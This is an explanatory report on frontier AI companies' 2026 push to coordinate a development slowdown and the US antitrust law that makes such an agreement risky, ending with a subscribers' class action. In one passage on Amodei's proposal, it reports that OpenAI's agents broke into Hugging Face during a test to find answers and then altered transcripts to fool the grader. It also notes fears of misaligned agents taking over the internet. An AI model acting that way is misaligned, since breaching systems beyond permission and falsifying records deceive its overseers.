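# Government participation in frontier AI safety coordination and the risk of collusion

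## Why AI companies asked to slow down together

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (also called xAI), train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2026 the leaders of several of these companies said publicly that their models were improving faster than safety work was progressing, and that the industry should slow down. They wanted to do so together, because a company that slows down alone mostly just lets a rival take its place, and they wanted the United States government to help or at least allow it.

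Competition law, known as antitrust law in the United States, is an obstacle to a joint slowdown of AI development because it prohibits agreements and conduct that suppress competition. A joint slowdown looks much like an output restriction, an agreement among rivals to make, develop or sell less than they otherwise would, and few agreements attract more suspicion. Officials can encourage the companies, sit in on their talks, supervise an agreement, exempt it from the law, or impose binding rules instead. The legal position differs in each case, but all of these responses carry some risk of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

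### The race argument

The companies' reasoning has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties each make the choice that is best for themselves, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose that two developers, A and B, must each either race or slow down. The numbers below are invented and show only how good each outcome is for the two companies, with A's payoff first.

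| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing, because racing wins it the lead. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing, since it gives up its position and the dangerous models arrive anyway, and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, describes what happens if only one company slows. It says a single company could pause immediately, but this "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less than a joint pause.

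A promise to slow down changes the companies' payoffs only if breaking it carries a penalty. Suppose a developer that breaks its promise loses p points. If its partner slows down, the developer gets 4 − p by racing and 3 by slowing, so slowing is better when p is greater than 1. If its partner races, the developer gets 2 − p by racing and 0 by slowing, so slowing is better only when p is greater than 2. With a penalty between 1 and 2, each company slows if it expects the other to slow and races if it expects the other to race. The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. If only one breach in four is detected, the penalty must exceed 4 points for the expected loss to exceed 1.

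It is hard to detect whether a company is still training models during a pause. Anthropic wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that the incentive to defect quietly is "enormous", because whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, says that a data centre training a model's successor looks exactly the same from the outside as one answering questions about recipes.

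The table is also too simple because it covers only one round. Companies that compete repeatedly can punish each other later. If each would race in every later round once the other had raced, these payoffs make slowing down worthwhile for any company that values the next round at least half as much as the present one. This requires no agreement, but each company must be able to see what the other is doing, and one round's lead must not decide the whole race.

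The two developers are also identical, unlike real ones. The New Indian Express column describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI. The preprint models a two-player race with four parameters: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Depending on their values, both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear being the only one, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. The prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on an assumption about what the companies believe. A developer convinced that its own racing might end in catastrophe would rate a solo lead below 3, and would then slow down whenever it could be sure that the others had. Anthropic wrote that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if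 other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company with those beliefs would make that statement, but so might one facing the ordinary dilemma, since the condition has never been met and the statement has required nothing of the company.

The table shows only the developers' payoffs. The public bears much of the danger from a race, and in a slowdown customers get models that arrive later or improve less. If "race" is replaced with "cut prices" and "slow" with "keep prices high", the same table describes two firms that would like to form a cartel. In that case customers are better off when the firms stay stuck at 2, 2.

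### Competition law and its enforcers

Collusion is an agreement between rivals to restrict competition with each other, whatever their stated motive. The case against it starts from the idea that markets are best governed by competition, which the Department of Justice adopted as the premise of a series of roundtables on deregulation. Competition pushes companies to keep prices down and improve their products. If rivals agree to compete less, they can all profit at their customers' expense, and customers rarely know enough to object. Colluding firms can usually offer a respectable reason, and outsiders have trouble telling whether it is sincere. For example, companies that agree to delay a new model so they can keep earning from the old one may use the same wording as companies that agree to delay it for safety.

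In the United States, the Justice Department can challenge such agreements through civil suits and criminal charges, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil cases. State attorneys general can sue independently, and the Federal Bar Association's *Antitrust Newsletter Summer 2026* (2026) describes them as increasingly willing to do so and to continue cases after federal officials have settled. Private plaintiffs, such as customers who think they have overpaid, can also sue, and subscribers have brought a class action against four AI companies.

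Approval from one enforcer does not bind the rest. The law firm Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) describes how the Justice Department declined to challenge Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. Twelve state attorneys general still sued to block the deal, then settled in September for commitments of their own, and a group of consumers pursued a separate suit. Courts apply different tests to mergers and to agreements between independent rivals, but the division of power among enforcers is the same. A company with informal approval from Washington could therefore still face a challenge from the other enforcers.

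### Five forms of coordination

Arrangements described as "coordination on safety" differ greatly in how much competition they remove. This table lists five, from least to most restrictive.

| Form of coordination | What the developers agree to do | What each still decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Tell one another about attacks, misuse and dangerous model behaviour | Its whole response |
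| Joint testing | Test models by the same methods, or test one another's models | What to do about the results |
| Common safety standards | Follow the same minimum practices, for instance in monitoring AI agents | What to build, and when to train and release it |
| Shared conditions for release | Hold back any model that has not met agreed conditions | How fast to train, and how to meet the conditions |
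| Coordinated slowdown | Delay or limit the training or release of models | Whatever the limit leaves open |

A pause, in which training or release stops for a time, is the strictest kind of coordinated slowdown because it restricts competition the most. It does not necessarily do the most for safety, since a prompt warning about a new kind of attack may prevent more harm than a badly designed pause.

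The boundaries can also shift in practice. A common standard becomes a condition for release once the companies agree not to release anything that falls short of it, and a condition that no existing model can meet is in effect a pause. A decision that a company makes by itself falls outside the scale because it involves no agreement with a rival. For example, OpenAI stopped training its latest model for a little over two weeks in the summer of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

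### From the June essay to the September request

The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June, as Scientific American reported. It discusses recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor. Anthropic said this point had not arrived and might never, but that the trend was towards it. By May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

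Anthropic concluded from this that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. It said that several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide in advance what triggers a pause, what lifts it, and who adjudicates. Anthropic warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, called the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control, which seems fair. Anthropic was describing an option and had not yet asked for legal relief.

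Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the more conventional request that month that the government make testing mandatory for risks in four areas. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* also described political institutions as very slow. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) lists the four areas as cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development. If the government requires every company to test, the companies do not have to agree on anything among themselves.

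Employees followed on 28 July, when more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to the text that the newsletter thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wanted these tools developed before anyone had to decide whether to use them. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The day after the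 statement appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development.

That same summer, OpenAI asked Congress whether competitors could lawfully coordinate a slowdown. A letter of 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, which they would negotiate jointly and outside parties could verify. The signatories did not regard the framework as a substitute for legislation, but they expected AI to move faster than government. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety bars. On the scale above, Pachocki's slowdowns could be decisions that each company makes alone, whereas the letter asked for an agreement.

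Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September and gave two reasons for his change of mind. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, chiefly because AI was helping to build AI. The other was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that the agents believed they would find some of the test's answers there, and that they later altered transcripts to trick the automated grader. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He argued that spending an extra year or two on safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but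 he did not propose halting training.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators employee-level access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. The second step raises legal problems, and it covers two very different forms of coordination, shared standards and a coordinated slowdown. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support".

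He wrote that, for antitrust reasons, it would help if the US government were to "mediate or at least enable these discussions", a passage that Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) holds against him. He also asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. The press usually uses "waiver" to mean an antitrust exemption, a statute that places defined conduct outside antitrust law and so binds agencies, courts and private plaintiffs. Mediation alone gives the companies no such protection. It is less clear how narrow he meant the waiver to be. PYMNTS, in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, describes it as permission to coordinate on safety measures. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes it as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which reaches the most restrictive end of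 the scale.

Amodei thought regulation would work better than a voluntary agreement. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate. He discussed legislation again in a second essay on 30 November.

Three of his rivals voiced support within hours of the essay, according to Miller, or within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express. Altman wrote the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, in a post reproduced by Zee News in *It can take over the internet*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that a slower pace was needed, according to The Indian Express. Miller says they endorsed "variations" of the proposal, and neither Altman's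 post nor Musk's mentions a waiver.

On 13 September Altman explicitly distanced himself from that part of the plan, writing that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Altman was writing about shared standards for misalignment, monitoring and safety, while the waiver in Miller's account concerns the speed of development. The two carry different legal risks. Miller thinks the companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

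Critics attributed the request to commercial self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked whether the industry should police itself at all. The American Conservative argued that heavy rules would crush newcomers and leave the incumbents with a cartel. In October the Trump administration similarly dismissed the companies' bid for an exemption as "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The criticism has some merit, because a joint slowdown prolongs the leading company's lead and so benefits it more than the table's equal payoffs of 3, 3 suggest. Amodei himself presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His willingness to accept evaluators unilaterally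 counts somewhat in his favour, though Townhall's columnist replies that a large company absorbs the cost of audits far more easily than a start-up. The rivals' endorsements do little to answer the criticism, since the men who gave them also run established companies.

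## How American antitrust law judges agreements between rivals

A sincere motive gives rivals little protection under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on agreements between companies. Section 1 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade in some way, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove that the companies made an agreement and that it restrains competition unreasonably. For some kinds of agreement, including most limits on output, proving that the agreement exists is enough to establish a violation.

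### What counts as an agreement

An agreement does not have to be in writing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the Justice Department's manual for criminal cases, which defines an agreement as an understanding or "meeting of the minds" between at least two competitors. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone acted on it. If two chief executives settled over dinner on a date to stop training, they would have made an agreement even if both companies kept training.

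OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 raises no Section 1 problem if OpenAI decided on it alone. Companies may also watch and react to one another, as petrol stations on the same road often do when they match each other's posted prices. Felstead cites the Supreme Court's decision in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007) for the rule that such tacit coordination does not violate Section 1. The same rule would cover developers who keep to a slower pace only because each expects the others to speed up if it does.

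Plaintiffs rarely find a signed contract, so courts often infer an agreement from parallel conduct together with "plus factors", circumstances that make it less likely that the firms acted independently. A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers' Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026) describes a recent example. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois allowed a suit to proceed against twelve makers of containerboard, the material used to make cardboard boxes, over seven rounds of price increases that added about 30 per cent. The buyers alleged that the makers controlled at least 85 per cent of the market and met often at their trade association. The judge was especially struck by the claim that they had all raised prices by $50 a ton on the same day, after two and a half years without an increase. She found an agreement plausible for six of the seven rounds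 but did not decide whether one existed.

Frontier AI shares some of these features. It has few leading companies, and several of them belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which members exchange safety information. Their leaders also discuss the pace of development in public, and a public invitation can become part of an agreement. The FTC and Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest* (2025), a joint filing in a lawsuit against three investment firms, argues that accepting an offer to join a common plan can be evidence of concerted action. It cites Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), in which a cinema chain sent the same letter of demands to eight film distributors, and each complied knowing that the others had received it. Altman accepted no particular terms in his September message of support for Amodei. A promise to stop training on a named date if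 Anthropic did too would look much more like an acceptance.

### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once a court finds an agreement, it has to choose a test. Under the per se rule, agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets or restrict output are illegal without any inquiry into their reasons or effects. Courts have seen enough of these agreements to presume that they do harm, so they don't require proof of it in each case. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's explanation in NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984) that courts condemn output limits this way because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". If a judge put a coordinated slowdown in this category, the developers' evidence about safety would be irrelevant.

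The Court struck down the NCAA's limits on televised college football even though it did not apply the per se rule. It declined to apply the rule because some industries cannot offer their product at all unless rivals agree on something. Football teams, for instance, must agree on the size of the field and the number of players. Courts may also decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement.

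Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, under which a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. As Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, explain, the court looks at the business, its condition before and after the restraint, and the restraint's history, nature and effect. The Supreme Court set out the usual order in Ohio v. American Express (2018):

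1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market, for example by raising prices or reducing output or quality.
2. The defendants show that the agreement also has a benefit for competition.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

Suppose four developers test one another's unreleased models, and a customer sues because new models now arrive later. The developers might answer that the tests catch faults and make the models more reliable, which customers value. The customer might reply that an independent laboratory could run the same tests without showing any developer a rival's unreleased model. The outcome would depend on the evidence for each claim.

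Courts also use a shortened version of the rule of reason, the "quick look", for agreements whose harm is obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics. In either version, the benefit at the second step must be a benefit to competition.

### Why safety is a weak defence

The leading case on safety as a defence is the Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned members from submitting competitive bids, so engineers could discuss fees only after a client had chosen them. The government sued under Section 1. The society argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger public health, safety and welfare.

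The Court rejected the engineers' argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition when it passed the antitrust laws. It called their defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and held that the rule of reason does not support a defence that assumes competition itself is unreasonable. Only Congress could exempt engineers on the ground that competitive bidding was dangerous, so the Court did not have to decide whether it was. The danger was plausible, since a client who compares bids can see the price but cannot easily judge the safety margin in a design, and the cheapest engineer may be the one who has left the smallest margin.

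Brundage and colleagues write that courts have consistently rejected defences based on safety or other public policy. The argument for a coordinated slowdown closely resembles the engineers' argument. It holds that developers who compete on speed cut corners on safety, so they should compete less. Developers would do better to argue that an agreement improves competition. Common tests, for example, could let customers compare how safe different models are, much as crash ratings help people choose a car. That argument works for testing and some standards, but it is much harder to make for a slowdown, whose purpose is to reduce competition over speed.

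### Carmakers and coal producers

A joint safety project can also delay safety improvements. The federal government had encouraged American carmakers to work together on devices to reduce exhaust fumes, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. The Justice Department then sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation to delay the devices from as early as 1953. According to the court's 1969 opinion, on vLex, the department also accused them of eliminating competition in researching, making and installing the equipment, and in buying patents for it.

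After eight months of negotiation, the two sides agreed on a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as its own order. The court entered it in October 1969. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine. The decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emission control technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States*. Both terms would matter to AI developers, who would probably share safety research and lobby together for common rules. The carmakers still faced private suits for treble damages, or three times the plaintiffs' losses, and in April 1970 a judicial panel consolidated these suits from around the country, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Equip*.

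The decree set no precedent, because no court had decided whether the allegations were true. It also concerned companies that allegedly held back a safety device, whereas AI developers in a slowdown would hold back the dangerous product. But an agreement on safety standards could have the effect alleged against the carmakers. If developers agree that none will introduce costlier monitoring until all do, the minimum standard also becomes the most any developer will do, and none can gain customers by being safer.

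The case most similar to a coordinated slowdown in AI development concerns coal. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, investment firms that hold large stakes in all nine publicly traded American coal companies. The states allege that the firms used their votes and influence to make these rivals produce less coal, partly to meet climate commitments, and profited when prices rose.

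The FTC and the Justice Department supported the states on the law. They argued that climate goals are no defence, just as airlines could not defend price fixing by saying it reduced the number of polluting flights. They relied on a 1990 Supreme Court decision that social justifications do not make a restraint of trade any less unlawful. They also argued that an agreement can restrict output even while total output rises, if output would have risen further without it. On that view, an agreed slowdown would restrict output even if models kept improving. Acting openly would not help either, since the FTC said in its announcement that public, industry-wide initiatives can violate the Sherman Act even when their members cite social concerns.

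The district court allowed the federal antitrust claims to proceed in August 2025. According to Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, the court treated the firms' joining a climate initiative within the same period as parallel conduct, and their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as a plus factor. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) notes that the court also relied on the firms' parallel public commitments. The common purpose that AI developers would offer in their defence could likewise become evidence against them.

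Vanguard settled in February 2026. It denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $29.5 million and, for five years, to stay out of organisations that advocate specific output or emissions targets. BlackRock and State Street fought on and got the case narrowed in November, but the judge kept claims that Iowa and Nebraska had brought for their electricity consumers (Jarvis, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*). Democrats won the attorney general's office in Texas and several other states that month, and observers think this could end the suit (Koenig, 2026, *AG Flips May Expand Dem Coalitions, Imperil BlackRock Case*).

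The August ruling decided only that the allegations were plausible, and the agencies' support was partly political. The FTC's chairman presented the filing as part of a fight against "left-wing ideologues". An administration that took AI risk more seriously than climate risk might not bring a similar case against developers, but its successor or a state attorney general still could. That case would be simpler than the one over coal, because the states have to connect investors to coal companies' decisions, whereas developers would be limiting their own products.

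### Whether catastrophic risk makes AI different

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI differs in kind from the industries in earlier cases. The possible harm is catastrophic and diffuse, and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. Competition mainly serves buyers, so developers can give their customers exactly what they want and still leave the public worse off. A company that buys a more capable model benefits from it but does not pay for the damage if another customer uses the model to attack a hospital. The scale is different too. After a bridge collapses, engineers can investigate and build the next one better, but there might be no such opportunity after the loss of control that Amodei fears.

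A court persuaded by this argument might treat a pause as an unfamiliar arrangement and judge it under the rule of reason. Felstead thinks the court might view pauses more favorably if they depend on test results and include monitoring.

The counterargument is that earlier disputes also involved harm to outsiders. An unsafe building can kill people who never hired its engineer, but the Supreme Court still rejected the engineers' appeal to public safety. Climate change harms people all over the world who have never bought American coal, and the agencies did not accept that as a defence either. The remaining difference is the size of the danger. To assess it, a judge would have to estimate how likely an unreleased model is to cause a disaster, using evidence that comes largely from companies with a financial interest in the agreement.

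The argument about outsiders is sound economics and gives Congress a good reason to consider legislation. As a defence in court, it has much the same weakness as the engineers' argument, because a judge would still have to find that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry. It is probably most useful for keeping an agreement out of the per se category, which would let the developers argue their case but would not ensure that they won. Their lawyers might advise against an agreement even if they thought it could survive. Felstead points out that a company would face years of litigation, treble damages, follow-on class actions and state attorneys general whom federal officials cannot restrain.

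### Legal risk in the five forms of coordination

Most cooperation on safety is much less risky than a pause. Felstead thinks that testing one another's models, sharing incident reports and developing models jointly are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most such efforts under the rule of reason. The table applies his analysis to the five forms of coordination. He does not discuss shared conditions for release separately from pauses, so their rating is inferred from the fact that a developer that fails the conditions has to withhold a product it could otherwise sell.

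| Form of coordination | Likely test | Legal risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Rule of reason | Low | Including prices, customer data or release dates |
| Joint testing | Rule of reason | Low | Revealing a rival's plans through its unreleased models |
| Common safety standards | Rule of reason | Low to moderate | Limiting how far a company may exceed the standard, or excluding smaller rivals |
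| Shared conditions for release | Uncertain | High | Making one company's release depend on another's results |
| Coordinated slowdown | Probably the per se rule | Very high | Fixing dates or limits for every company |

Courts apply the per se rule to price fixing and market division, even when the companies call their agreement a safety measure. Two developers would be fixing prices if they agreed not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that both could afford safety research. They would be dividing the market if they agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers to avoid duplicating safety work.

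Fear of antitrust law may also limit cooperation that would probably be lawful. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, but only on models already released to the public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have excluded unreleased models because they feared regulators. He offers no direct evidence, and companies have other reasons to keep unreleased models from a competitor.

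### Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme

The most developed proposal for a pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who published *Coordinated pausing* in 2023. Felstead sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops work on similar models and does not publish related research.
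3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and stop developing and deploying similar models.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

If a test showed that developer A's model could help someone build a biological weapon, for instance, developers B and C would have to stop work on similar models even if theirs had never failed a test. This pause keeps B and C from overtaking A while A deals with the problem. It also creates the main legal difficulty, because A's test result limits what B and C can sell.

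Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of the scheme. In the voluntary version, developers don't promise to pause and face only public pressure to do so. Felstead sees little antitrust risk here because there is no agreement. But public pressure may not outweigh the reward for taking the lead.

OpenAI's charter shows how a voluntary pause can turn into an agreement. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but it could hardly assist a rival that had not accepted its help. The charter says OpenAI will work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". Felstead thinks such an agreement could violate Section 1, although the charter is so vague about what would trigger the promise that OpenAI may never have to keep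 it.

Under a formal pausing agreement, developers sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to notify one another when a model fails, and to pause until they meet the safety thresholds. Felstead considers the antitrust risk substantial, since a court could treat the contract as a plain output restriction and apply the per se rule.

With a common auditor, each developer instead signs a separate contract with the same outside body, which runs the tests and tells developers when to pause. Felstead finds this more defensible, but notes that one firm's failure still restricts another firm's output. The separate contracts may not help much, because a court could find a single plan behind them. No developer would sign unless it expected its rivals to sign too, much as each film distributor in Interstate Circuit knew the others had received the same proposal.

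An independent auditor with objective tests would at least give the developers an argument for the rule of reason. Felstead compares this arrangement to cases in which a product depends on cooperation, as football does. The comparison seems weak because a football match requires common rules, whereas developers already sell models without a common pause. The auditor could reduce the legal risk by pausing only the developer whose model had failed, but rivals could then overtake that developer, which is the problem the scheme is meant to solve. Alaga and Schuett also describe a version in which the law requires the pause. Felstead sees no antitrust violation in that case because the developers would be obeying the law rather than an agreement.

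### Why a credible pause proves an agreement

In Felstead's view, the features that make a pause effective also establish the existence and terms of an agreement. With a written commitment, each developer knows what to expect from the others, and a plaintiff doesn't have to infer an agreement from conduct. If developer A notifies developer B of a failed test, B learns about a danger, but also learns that A's next model will be late. If B then stops work the same week, the notice links B's decision to A's. Verification creates records of who stopped, when, and who checked.

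Penalties are especially hard to explain as independent conduct, because a company acting on its own has no reason to accept a fine for changing its mind. Yet the pause may not hold without penalties, and as the earlier example showed, they must exceed what a developer could gain by racing. A penalty that large would suggest to a court that the developers expected to profit by releasing more than the agreement allowed.

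Many cartels collapse because their members cannot detect or punish cheating. A verified pause would let AI developers do both, by monitoring one another's training and punishing anyone who broke the agreement. They could then use the same system to delay a release that threatened their profits. Antitrust law therefore reasonably treats such monitoring and punishment as suspect, even when the developers' motives are good.

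Developers could reduce the legal risk by giving up the promises and penalties. Each could publish its own conditions for pausing and let outside evaluators publish test results, so that the others could see when it had paused. This would come close to lawful parallel conduct, provided the developers did not settle the conditions together beforehand. Some risk would remain, because the judge in the coal case let the claims proceed partly on the basis of parallel public commitments and a shared moral purpose. Also, nothing would bind a developer to its published conditions if a rival began to pull ahead.

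## The subscribers' lawsuit against four AI companies

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his proposal, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The case is Buist v. Anthropic. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the four are from Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to bring a class action on behalf of every paying subscriber to those services in the country. A judge must approve the class before they can represent it.

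### What the subscribers allege

The subscribers say that the four companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, largely on 12 September. They point to Amodei's essay and the public replies by Altman, Musk and Hassabis the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They trace the start of the coordination to the July statement in which employees of several companies described the pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They claim to be harmed because AI will now improve more slowly than it would under competition, making a paid subscription worth less.

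The subscribers also allege private contacts. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) lists meetings between the companies, a working group that had operated since July, and OpenAI's question to Congress about whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Hetzscholdt credits the post to ChatGPT-5.6, so its account of the complaint calls for some caution. The post also cites a Reuters report, based on comments by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety coordination for several weeks.

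The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They therefore accept Amodei's request for a waiver, the employees' appeal to Washington and OpenAI's question to Congress, which were all requests to government, though they can still use them as evidence of what the companies were planning. They have to find the agreement itself in Amodei's call for limits on the pace of development, his rivals' endorsements, and whatever the companies told one another in private.

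CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the subscribers' argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". That argument is very close to the Supreme Court's reasoning against the engineers in 1978. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, goes further and says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. He and Amodei therefore both fear a catastrophe but disagree about whether competition makes one more likely. Under the 1978 ruling, the judge should not have to settle that question.

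### Whether public support amounts to an agreement

The companies can first try to end the case with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a claim. Judges once dismissed a complaint only if the plaintiff could prove "no set of facts" that would justify a remedy, according to *Restraints of Trade*, a legal text on vLex. The Supreme Court adopted a stricter test in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), which requires the alleged facts to make the claim plausible, not merely possible. They do not have to make it probable, so a complaint can survive even if the judge doubts that the plaintiff will prove it.

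In Twombly, telephone and internet subscribers accused the large regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. Their main evidence was that the companies had stayed out. The Court ordered the case dismissed because each company had good reasons of its own to stay out. The subscribers also quoted one chief executive as saying that competing in a neighbour's territory might make quick money but would not be right, but the Court noted that he had also called it bad business.

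Two years later, in Ashcroft v. Iqbal, the Court explained how to apply the test. A judge first sets aside statements that are only conclusions, such as "the defendants agreed to slow down", and then asks whether the remaining facts make the claim plausible.

The AI subscribers have some facts that the phone customers lacked. Amodei publicly proposed a plan that included limits on the pace of AI progress, and three rivals quickly expressed support. This somewhat resembles the invitation and acceptance in Interstate Circuit, the case about the film distributors. A company that expects its rivals to keep racing also has little commercial reason to promise to slow down, so a judge might infer that each company expected the others to join.

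But the public statements contain no specific terms, such as a date, a model or a limit on training. Musk's "Dario is right" could mean that the danger is real, that outside evaluators are a good idea, or that every company should slow down. The only specific promise Altman matched was to admit evaluators, which does not limit how fast either company develops AI. Amodei also asked the government to make the discussions possible, which suggests he did not think the companies had already reached an agreement.

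Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The subscribers can present this as a decision to go ahead without permission, while OpenAI can answer that he was writing only about safety standards.

The subscribers also lack evidence of parallel conduct. The containerboard makers allegedly raised prices by the same amount on the same day, and the states in the coal case allege that coal companies cut production. The AI executives made similar statements, but there is no public evidence that their companies then slowed down in a similar way.

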